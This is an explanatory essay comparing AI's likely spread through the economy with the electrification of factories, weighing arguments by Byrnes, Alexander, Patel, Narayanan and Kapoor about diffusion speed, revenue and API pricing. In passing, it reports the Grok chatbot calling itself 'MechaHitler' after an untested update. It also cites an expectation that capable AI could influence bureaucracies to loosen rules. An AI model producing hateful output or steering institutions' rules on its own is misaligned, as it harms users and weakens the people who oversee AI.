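# Does AI delivered as software escape the delays that spread earlier technologies out over decades?

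## Why earlier technologies reached different industries at different times

Steam power, electricity and computers were useful to nearly every industry, but each changed a few lines of work early and others a generation later. Artificial intelligence (AI) may avoid such delays because suppliers deliver it as software over the internet. A hospital and a law firm can receive it on the same day, and neither has to put up a new building to use it. Whether it does avoid them depends on what caused the earlier delays, which economists have most often studied using the electrification of American factories between about 1880 and 1930 as their model.

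Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts them with a better bread oven, which makes bakers more productive and does little for anyone else. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called the third feature "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the general technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote their example of the electric motor, which saved some energy but mattered more because it let engineers design better factories. The term can be applied quite broadly. One list that David and Wright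 discuss runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet and includes the factory system, and they doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions.

A technology's *delay* in a field is the time between its becoming usable and its having a large effect there. Its *stagger* is the difference in delay between the first field affected and the last. Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in 1960, and eye surgeons treated a patient with one the following year. A supermarket in Ohio began scanning barcodes by laser in 1974, Sony began selling a compact disc player with a laser in it in 1982, and telephone companies opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in 1988. If we use first use as a rough stand-in for large effect, the delay was one year in eye surgery and 28 in transatlantic telephony, so the stagger was 27 years. If every field had waited 28 years, the stagger would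 have been zero despite the long delay. The delays differed because each field needed different things besides the laser itself. Grocers needed manufacturers to print codes on their packages, and telephone companies needed glass clear enough to carry light under an ocean.

Firms mostly reach an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet to a model run by its supplier. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Integration is the work of connecting a technology to an organisation's systems, records, procedures and permissions so that it is useful there. A firm can get access through an API within minutes, but whether integration will also go faster than it used to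 is disputed.

Four causes account for most of the delay in the earlier cases. First, firms had to replace equipment. Electricity in the factory was an embodied technology, one that a firm can use only by buying new equipment or buildings that contain it. Most firms already had installed equipment, meaning the machines, buildings, software and records that a new technology must replace or work with. Second, workers had to retrain and managers had to reorganise. Third, governments had to change rules written for older arrangements. Fourth, somebody had to tailor the general technology to each use. The cost of adapting a working technology to one task in one organisation can be called a last-mile cost.

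Spending on training, reorganisation, data and new procedures is called complementary investment, because a new technology yields little without it. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives a longer list that includes new skills, forms of organisation, regulatory frameworks and habits of mind, and judges that putting them all in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". Firms pay for much of this before they see any return, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists now call the productivity J-curve.

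### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A typical American factory in 1880 ran all its machines from a single steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the arrangement from engineering journals of the time. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and when a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

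Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The early adopters were printers, clothing makers and textile mills, for which cleanliness and steady speed were worth paying for. In 1889, printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the motor capacity in manufacturing.

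In the 1890s engineers began to replace the long shaft with "group drive," in which each department had its own motor turning a short shaft for the machines nearby. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors this way. A manager could stop one department without stopping the rest, and an architect could add a wing at right angles to the main building, which had been very awkward with belts and shafts. Factories that switched typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal.

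The last step was to replace the shafting with a separate motor for each machine, an arrangement called "unit drive". Separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor shared between the same machines, since each had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, light the floor properly and enlarge a department without rehanging shafts. At a meeting in 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of output gains of 20 or 30 percent, and sometimes more, from the same floor space, machines and workforce. These figures are probably somewhat high, since manufacturers who were pleased with their motors were the most likely to report. Still, such gains explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed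 motors even if they used several times the power.

Some engineers advocated unit drive in the 1890s, but it did not become the usual method until after the First World War. An engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. The technology was therefore usable for about a quarter of a century before most factories used it in its best form.

### Why owners kept serviceable plants

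Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that an old steam-driven plant costs 100 a year to run. A new electric plant with the same output would cost 80 a year to run, plus 30 a year in capital cost, meaning the interest and depreciation on what the owner spends to build it. The new plant is better, and the owner should still keep the old one, because 100 is less than 110. What the old plant cost to build does not enter into it, since scrapping the plant will not bring that money back. Now let improvements reduce the new plant's running cost to 60. The comparison becomes 100 against 90, and it pays to scrap a plant that still works perfectly well. In general, an owner keeps the old plant as long as

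running cost of old plant < running cost of new plant + capital cost of new plant.

A firm that has no plant yet must pay for a building and machines whichever kind it chooses. If a new steam-driven plant would cost 25 a year in capital, the newcomer compares 125 for steam with 110 for electricity and goes electric, while an established firm facing the same prices in the same year rightly stays with steam. Power companies saw roughly this pattern. Devine reports that they had less success with firms that already generated their own electricity than with firms that were building, and that few manufacturers would write off installed equipment early. He mentions a shoe factory in Maine that turned its long shafts by electric motor until 1962. David and Wright likewise attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing serviceable plants was unprofitable.

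A fall in running cost from 80 to 60 could have come from better use of the factory, but hardly from cheaper energy. In Devine's sources, fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a unit of output, so even free power would have cut a total cost of 110 by only about 3. By contrast, if a plant produces 30 percent more for the same outlay, a running cost of 80 per unit drops to about 62 (setting aside materials, which rise with output). Engineers were slow to discover better layouts, and until they had learned what to do with a motor on every machine, the new plant was often not good enough to justify scrapping the old one under the replacement rule.

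Many owners also chose a compromise called group drive, adding motors to a shop that kept its shafts, belts and floor plan. David and Wright point out that this put more capital into factories without much changing how they worked. This is one reason the gains from electric motors lagged behind their spread.

When replacing equipment early isn't worth the cost, owners wait until it wears out, so the speed of adoption depends on how long the equipment lasts. If an industry's plant lasts 40 years and its firms replace an equal share each year, they will have replaced half of it after 20 years. If the equipment lasts five years, they reach that point in two and a half. Two industries offered the same technology on the same day could therefore reach the halfway point seventeen and a half years apart from this difference alone. Growth also shortens the wait. Devine gives output growth of around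 10 percent a year for petroleum refining, electrical equipment and transport equipment in the first quarter of the twentieth century. An industry whose capacity grows at that rate doubles it in a little over seven years, so half of its plant is newer than that even if it scraps nothing.

### Power companies, workers and machine tools

Replacement cannot explain everything, because owners' options for powering a new plant also changed. Until about the First World War, most electrified factories made their own electricity. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on power generated on site; by 1919, 57 percent ran on power bought from utilities. Larger steam turbines and longer transmission lines had made central generation much cheaper. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3 percent a year in 1892–1902, by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade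 and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

Energy was a small part of costs, but its price still mattered, most likely because buying power spared a firm the cost of building its own power station. Many small manufacturers could not afford one and had until then rented a share of a turning shaft along with their floor space. For them, the utility lowered the capital cost in the replacement rule more than the running cost.

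In David and Wright's account of the American case, the rules that mattered most were those governing these power companies. They stress that rates fell partly for political reasons. States largely replaced towns and cities as the regulators of utilities, and changes in the law helped capital flow into holding companies that ran regional networks. A company cannot easily build a regional grid if every town along the line sets its own terms. Once the rules changed, every kind of factory in the region could get cheap power.

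Changes in the workforce had separate causes. More than a million European immigrants a year had entered the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted the flow, and legislation in the early 1920s closed it off. Relative to other prices, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years before. Fewer workers left their jobs, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright argue that this suited the electrified factory, because steady, experienced workers were worth more on a fast, tightly connected line that was easily disrupted, and because a motor on each machine left more to the operator's judgement. Employers wanted people who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another more than they wanted people trained in electrical work, and they took a high-school education as a sign of those abilities.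 American schools had begun to produce such people in large numbers just before the 1920s, for reasons that had little to do with electrification.

Finally, tailoring electric motors and machines to each other took years. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1901 most machine tools still could not take a motor directly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models. An engineer named Duncan complained that year that only a "complete re-design" would do, and a 1928 textbook still described this as only a trend. Trades also needed different motors. Direct-current motors threw sparks, a serious danger in the lint-filled air of a textile mill. Alternating-current motors did not spark, but their speed was practically fixed, so they did not suit shops whose machines had to run at many speeds.

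Factories did not always pay for working all this out on their own floors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. It took on these last-mile costs because they stood in the way of selling electricity, and it expected to earn the money back from those sales.

### A long delay and a narrow stagger

According to Devine, electric motors provided under 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright give similar figures for 1919 and 1929. They also report that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth in output per hour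 of work also rose, from a trend of 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in the 1920s.

The delay, then, was about forty years, but more surprisingly, it differed little between industries. Productivity grew faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19 in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transportation equipment, and only because its productivity had grown exceptionally fast in the earlier decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered industries for separate reasons, and "yeast" growth, which raises the whole economy together. They found that growth in the 1920s was yeast-like, whereas Harberger had found mushroom-like growth in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. So a technology can take decades to raise productivity and still do so in most industries at about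 the same time.

The figures behind this result are averages over whole decades, so they cannot distinguish an industry whose productivity growth picked up in 1920 from one where this happened in 1927. They also cover only manufacturing, and gains in the 1920s varied widely across the economy. Total factor productivity rose over the decade by about 76 percent in manufacturing, 41 percent in mining and 14 percent in farming. The date an industry first used a technology can also differ from the date it saw large effects. Printers were well ahead in using motors in 1889, but they did not have a productivity boom a generation before everyone else.

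The sources suggest that many industries adopted the technology at about the same time because the last obstacles to be removed were ones they shared. Within a few years, utility power became cheap, labour became expensive and conditions became good for investment in new plants. Obstacles specific to one industry, such as lint in textile mills, would be expected to make industries adopt at different times. If so, the length of a delay depends on how hard the obstacles are to remove, but the differences in timing between industries depend on how much their obstacles differ.

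Electricity's share of the surge is less certain than the surge's timing. David and Wright attribute the surge to two largely independent developments that coincided in the 1920s, the new power system and the new labour market. They also present evidence on electricity in particular. The capital needed per unit of output fell during the 1920s in all but two of 17 industry groups, after rising in all of them in 1899–1909, and it fell more where electrification had gone further. One would expect this if factories were removing shafts and belts and moving work through faster, but another cause could have favoured the same industries. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926. It reports that those who electrified increased both productivity and output relative to those who did not, with mixed effects on their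 workers. This strengthens the case that electricity contributed to the national surge, but does not show by how much.

### Late starters, other technologies and the limits of the parallel

Britain went through the same change later and faster. Its electricity came from a patchwork of small local companies, and Parliament did not create a Central Electricity Board until 1926. Engineers then built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far through British manufacturing as through American. David and Wright explain this as the advantage of a follower, which can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's experiments and mistakes. On this view, part of a pioneer's delay is the time it takes to learn how to use the technology, and later adopters can avoid that part.

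Britain caught up in its use of electric motors but not in productivity growth. In manufacturing, that growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, still far below the American pace of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute this partly to training, because apprenticeship was declining in Britain and no new form of technical schooling had replaced it. Educating a workforce differently takes longer than the four years Britain needed to build its grid.

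Electricity was not unusually slow by historical standards. Steam was slower, and its gains in Britain came only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Kishtainy summarises, because the industries using it were at first too small a part of the economy. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied a great deal between technologies and between countries, and they were shorter for newer technologies. These estimates show how long countries took to adopt a technology, but not how far apart the industries within a country were. A technology can also be adopted long before it has a large effect, as happened over four decades with electric motors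 in American factories.

The pace at which electric motors spread is not a reliable timetable for later technologies. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) did much to encourage the comparison by setting the history of electrification beside the puzzle of computers that seemed to do little for productivity. By one measure of each, the share of factory power coming from motors on the shop floor grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the share of equipment services coming from computers grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. David and Wright warn that such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidence. In their view, people around 1990 could reasonably say from this history that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but they could not predict that a boom must follow or when, because the path of a new technology depends on decisions that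 firms and governments have yet to make.

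## Three views of whether AI escapes the delays

Much of the disagreement over how fast AI will spread is about whether it is more like a machine that a firm buys or a worker that it hires. A firm that buys a motor has to decide where to put it and what to rebuild around it, but a firm that hires an engineer can leave much of that to the engineer. Some writers compare AI to a new workforce and expect it to spread far faster than electricity did, while others think electricity is the better comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, agrees that a true artificial worker would spread fast, and takes the slow uptake of existing models as a sign that they are not true artificial workers.

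Several of these writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what capable people can do. They define it differently, and not all of them think today's models are on the way to it.

### AI as a new workforce

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that AGI won't need decades to fit into the economy. He says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit in immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Patel quotes the passage with approval in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025).

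The comparison covers most of the causes that delayed electricity. Suppose an engineer from Lagos joins a toolmaker in Stuttgart. She works at an existing desk with existing software, so the firm replaces no equipment. She reads the manuals, asks her colleagues what the manuals leave out and learns what each customer wants, so she does most of the work of adapting to the firm herself. Nobody else has to retrain. Only rules may delay her, if she needs a visa or a licence. An AI system that could do the same would replace the last-mile cost of each new task with a short period of learning on the job.

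Byrnes thinks economists overlook this possibility because of their vocabulary. In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he describes AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that could found and run companies, do research and learn new skills on its own. Economists tend to class it as capital because it is not human, so they expect it to be like other machines, including in needing somebody else to find a use for it. Byrnes thinks it would be more like labour. He cites the precedent of the human population, which found new work as it grew from a few thousand to 8 billion people with an $80 trillion economy.

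*Foom & Doom 1*, another of his 2025 essays, distinguishes three expectations about who will fit AI to a particular job, such as a workflow in industrial design. Economists expect people to do it. Researchers who think that large language models (the AI behind chatbots, trained mainly on text) will grow into AGI expect other AI systems to do it. Byrnes expects that nobody will have to. Human brains all share basically one design, yet a person who wants to take up industrial design just learns it. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control likewise gets better at it within hours, without anyone running a research project first.

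Byrnes is writing about AI that does not exist yet. He believes that language models will never reach this level and that a different kind of AI will, probably in 5 to 25 years. His argument therefore does not apply to how fast hospitals or law firms will adopt the models of 2026. Judging how much of their own integration work current AI agents can do requires separate evidence.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In it, Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, makes an argument about systems that people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that use lags decades behind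 invention where mistakes are serious.

Alexander replies that they looked only at the most cautious adopters. Before a hospital could use one of the older prediction tools, its medical director had to win over colleagues, pay the supplier millions of dollars, hire technicians to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and send doctors to training sessions. A doctor can check a treatment plan with a chatbot just by typing it in, and in one study that Alexander cites, 76 percent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study reported that use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He argues that language models are so general, and in some ways so like people, that a lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal, and that many people do this against their employers' rules. A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in March similarly contrasts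 language models with electricity, because the models went straight to individuals. Perhaps 800 million to one billion people now use them each week.

Alexander concludes that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. His example is the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, in July 2025. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

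He thinks adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matters most. Laboratories face little regulation, understand AI better than anyone and already use their own latest models, so few of the usual obstacles apply to them. He expects AI to speed up their AI research until they have systems far more capable than people. Those systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He sees early signs of government adoption in a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. He concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but does not think they are insurmountable.

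Alexander's figures measure how quickly people began to use AI, but a delay ends only when the effect is large. For example, American printers adopted motors early but had no early productivity boom. Similarly, a doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot may give better care, but her shifts and the hospital's records and billing stay the same.

His point about bold adopters fits some fields better than others. A software company that adopts AI early can take customers from slower rivals, who must then catch up. Criminal courts don't compete for cases, so one that adopts early puts no such pressure on the rest. Bold adopters could therefore shorten the delay in the first fields to adopt AI without shortening it in the last, which would widen the gap between them. Alexander could probably accept this, since he expects some laggards to resist for as long as they can and thinks they matter little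 to the outcome.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI's effects will be slow but not necessarily small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect slow effects because a new capability must pass through several stages before it changes much. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with law firms. A new language model is an advance in methods, and a better legal research tool that uses the model is a product. Persuading law firms to take up the tool is a further step. One might add a last step, in which the firms change how they staff cases, train junior lawyers and charge clients.

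How fast AI methods improve is limited by how researchers work. In passages that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that ideas advance as fast. AI researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, on which today's leading models depend. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends little on this limit, since they say it applies even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

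Products take time because developers cannot learn everything from text or simulation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. Medicine has the same problem. The records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

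Alexander denies that this is a speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so he blames the two decades on software that learns inefficiently, which better AI could fix. He is probably right about learning, but a manufacturer also has to show that its cars are safe. There is about one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a manufacturer needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars do no worse, however quickly the software learned to drive.

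Narayanan says early adoption happens at human speed. In a survey he and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25 percent more productive in each hour they used it. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults after three years, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and the comparison doesn't account for how much people used either.

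Alexander objects that hours are a poor measure of importance. He points out that most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. His objection is stronger now that an AI agent can work for hours while its user does something else. The survey is also more than two years old, so it cannot show how much people use AI in late 2026.

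Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, because organisations have to change how they work and governments sometimes have to change laws. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories.

These limits lead to the most important claim in the argument, that better AI does not remove barriers that lie outside the AI. Take a drug that needs ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for trials and approval. AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2. In general, if a share *s* of the time lies outside what AI can speed up, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the time needed falls to

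*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

of what it was. However large *k* becomes, the result never falls below *s*, which is 0.8 for this drug. Alexander's hope that advanced AI will help to cut red tape amounts to saying that *s* will shrink as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 companion essay, they maintain their thesis even for AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that individuals, organisations and governments have many chances to shape how that happens, even after a sudden advance in a laboratory.

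They also write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it. But saying that people should keep such limits in place doesn't mean that they will. X had full control over whether to deploy Grok, and it put the chatbot back online. An external limit is only as strong as the company's caution when one company can decide alone, and is stronger when a regulator, an insurer or a court must also agree.

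Even if the speed limits are real, they may not last. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The four stages explain a slow start well, but they imply continued slow change only if advanced AI leaves the limits about where they are, which Alexander disputes.

### Slow uptake as a sign of missing ability

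When Patel was writing, AI had not produced much economic value outside programming. He rejects slow diffusion as an excuse and concludes that the models lacked the ability. Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and if models were really like people on a server, firms would find them much easier to take on than new employees. Such a model could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and absorb the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring would also be less risky. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that had vetted one AI worker could start another copy.

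Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. Human workers are valuable because they learn how one office works, or how to read one laboratory's microscope slides, without anyone building a training programme for it. As evidence, he notes that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This would make little sense if the companies expected models to learn such things at work soon. One reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to the company. He expects human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years and AGI to arrive within a decade or two. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95 percent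 of knowledge-work jobs.

Patel argues that AI would spread quickly if it were as able as a person, and that since it has not spread quickly, it is not as able as a person. Byrnes accepts the whole argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that such an AI would spread quickly, because they think even very capable AI would face external barriers. Alexander would dispute the claim that AI has not spread quickly, because he thinks it has and that people have looked for it in the wrong places.

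Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and organisations at the Wharton School, raises a difficulty for the first step: much of what makes firms work is unwritten. A model that reads every file in a company might learn the official complaints procedure but not that staff abandoned it years ago and now ring someone in accounts. Patel could answer that new employees have the same problem and solve it by watching and asking. That seems right, but then the AI worker would no longer be useful within minutes. It would need access to meetings and patient colleagues, some of whom may fear that they are training their replacement. Even so, this adds weeks or months, far less than the decades that electricity took to spread.

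A more serious problem is that a firm can hire quickly without reorganising quickly. New employees usually fill places in an existing organisation, much like the motors that owners added to old shops under group drive. A firm could take on a thousand AI workers in a week and still spend years finding out which departments, approvals and meetings it no longer needs. Patel's argument is therefore a better reason to expect quick uptake than to expect a large effect soon. The gap between uptake and effect would be smaller if AI workers were cheap enough for uptake alone to have a large effect, or if new firms could start without the old structure.

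### How far revenue has closed the gap

Patel tests his view against the AI laboratories' revenue. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that firms would gladly spend trillions a year on AI that could do their jobs. By his estimate, the laboratories' revenue in December 2025 was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI could do those jobs.

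His figure for pay is plausible. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, and workers receive roughly half of that. If knowledge workers get between a third and two-thirds of all pay, they earn very roughly $20 trillion to $40 trillion. But even then, the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than to his four. A ten-thousandth of those sums is $2 billion to $4 billion, and OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

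The gap between AI revenue and knowledge workers' pay has since narrowed. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on one source for a figure from the end of July. No auditor has checked either figure. A run rate also projects a recent period over a full year, so a fast-growing company has earned less than its run rate over the past twelve months. Taken at face value, the two figures add up to about $135 billion, or 0.3 to 0.7 percent of knowledge workers' pay. Revenue would have to grow another 150 to 300 times to match that pay, so the gap is now 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's revenue grew about three and a half times, which closes a little over half of one order of magnitude.

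That growth is fast, but it covers only a small part of the distance. Patel expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and these two companies are already at the low end of that range. This is some evidence against his remark that models become more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Revenue also understates what AI can do, because competition lowers prices. Suppose AI did every knowledge worker's job, work worth $20 trillion in wages, and competing suppliers sold it for a twentieth of that. Their revenue would be $1 trillion, more than an order of magnitude less than the wages. Patel himself expects competition between the laboratories to stay fierce. Byrnes makes a similar point about gross domestic product, which he thinks could rise only modestly during a great upheaval if the new technology were cheap and regulation kept other things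 expensive. Revenue can also overstate what AI can do, because some of it comes from people who use chatbots for recipes or company, which replaces no knowledge work.

Revenue growth does not show which view is right either. Sales rise when models improve, as Patel would expect, but also when customers finish integrating models they could have used a year earlier, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Sales of a single, unchanged model could help separate the two explanations. If customers kept buying more of it long after its release, the model's limited ability could not have been the only thing holding them back. If their spending jumped within weeks of a better model's release and then levelled off, Patel's explanation would look stronger. This comparison is hard to make because suppliers replace their models so often.

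### The questions of fact

Byrnes complains that the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed, without discussing it, that no new technique would go far beyond today's language models within ten years. Byrnes doesn't mind writers making this assumption if they state it. People who apply the immigrant argument to existing models make the opposite mistake by crediting today's AI with the abilities of a system that nobody has built. Evidence about adoption in 2026 can settle disputes about present systems, but it bears only indirectly on systems that do not exist.

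There is little dispute that offices already have the equipment they need, since a firm can use a language model through its existing computers. How much physical work AI will change, and how soon, is still an open question. Alexander admits that factories are harder. Byrnes thinks AGI could master a new robot within hours, but somebody would still have to build the robots. So far this dispute is mostly about hypothetical systems.

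People disagree about how much tailoring present AI systems need. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that language models have made a translation program relatively trivial to develop, but they see no such trend in work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Patel thinks present models need too much special training for each small task. Alexander thinks people already fit them into all sorts of work just by asking questions. Researchers can already measure how much tailoring a model needs before it is useful in a given field. Byrnes's claim that no one will need to do any tailoring applies only to future AI.

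Firms can already partly test whether AI can integrate itself by giving an agent access to their systems and seeing how much of the connecting it does without help. The immigrant argument depends on a much more capable AI, one that notices what an organisation lacks, wins people's cooperation and keeps learning for months. Byrnes and Patel agree that the models of 2025 could not do this.

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms must change their structure before AI has a large effect, while Alexander thinks the most important uses do not depend on such changes. Firms that have used AI for a year or two can provide evidence on this. A hypothetical case is harder to test. If AGI could found and run companies, as Byrnes supposes, it would not have to wait for old firms to reorganise, and would have the same advantage as a newly built factory in the age of steam.

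Rules already slow some uses of AI and not others. A hospital may need approval for a diagnostic tool while its doctors consult chatbots on their own phones. The dispute is partly about how much this informal use can achieve before someone has to change a rule, and partly about AI that does not yet exist. Alexander expects highly capable systems to help their owners get rules relaxed, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the power to refuse.

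## Replacing equipment: what customers are spared and what suppliers must build

Factory owners had to buy their electric motors, but a firm can pay by the word to use a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. This removes most of the equipment cost that once kept owners from replacing their old plants, at least for firms whose existing software can exchange data with a model. Suppliers still have to buy the equipment, and they are now adding so much of it that memory chips and electricity have become scarce.

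### What happens when a firm calls a model

Suppose an insurer wants a summary of every letter it receives about a claim. Its claims program sends a request over the internet to the supplier. The request contains the letter, an instruction to summarise it, the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. The supplier's servers check the key and pass the text to chips that already hold the model in memory. The chips process the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write the summary one token at a time. The supplier sends the summary back within seconds, and the claims program files it with the letter.

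Suppliers charge by the token, with separate rates for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes, and discounts for text that a customer sends repeatedly, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). In 2025, customers in their data paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million written. At those prices, summarizing a 1,500-token letter in 500 tokens would cost about a third of a cent, and summarizing 100,000 such letters would cost about $300.

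The name of the model is one line of text in the request. When a better model comes out, the insurer can change that line, and the next letter goes to different software on the supplier's chips. The insurer should still test the new model, because its programmers worded the instructions to suit the old one. For example, if the new model writes dates in another format, the claims program may not be able to read them. Changing the line takes minutes and testing may take weeks, but neither requires anyone to install hardware at the insurer's offices.

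### How fast customers move to new models

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one API, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses these figures to track paid use of Anthropic's models up to mid-2025, and finds that nearly all of it moved to the newest model within two months. iPhone owners were slower to install a free update. Half of eligible phones had moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 after about five weeks, and 70 percent after about five months.

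When total use is growing, an old model's share can fall even if no customer switches away from it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, reports that OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. If use of one supplier's models grew fivefold and all the growth went to its new model, the old model's share would fall to 20 percent. But Fradkin also found that absolute use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose after Anthropic released the new model in February 2025, which means that many customers did switch.

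The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of Gemini tokens on OpenRouter fell from all to less than half within about a month of the first Gemini 2.5 releases, but it was still the most used Gemini model. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models, having chosen a marketplace that exists partly to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young, startup-like developers, and nearly half of recent tokens went to programming. A bank with a direct contract and a committee that approves each model would probably take longer to switch.

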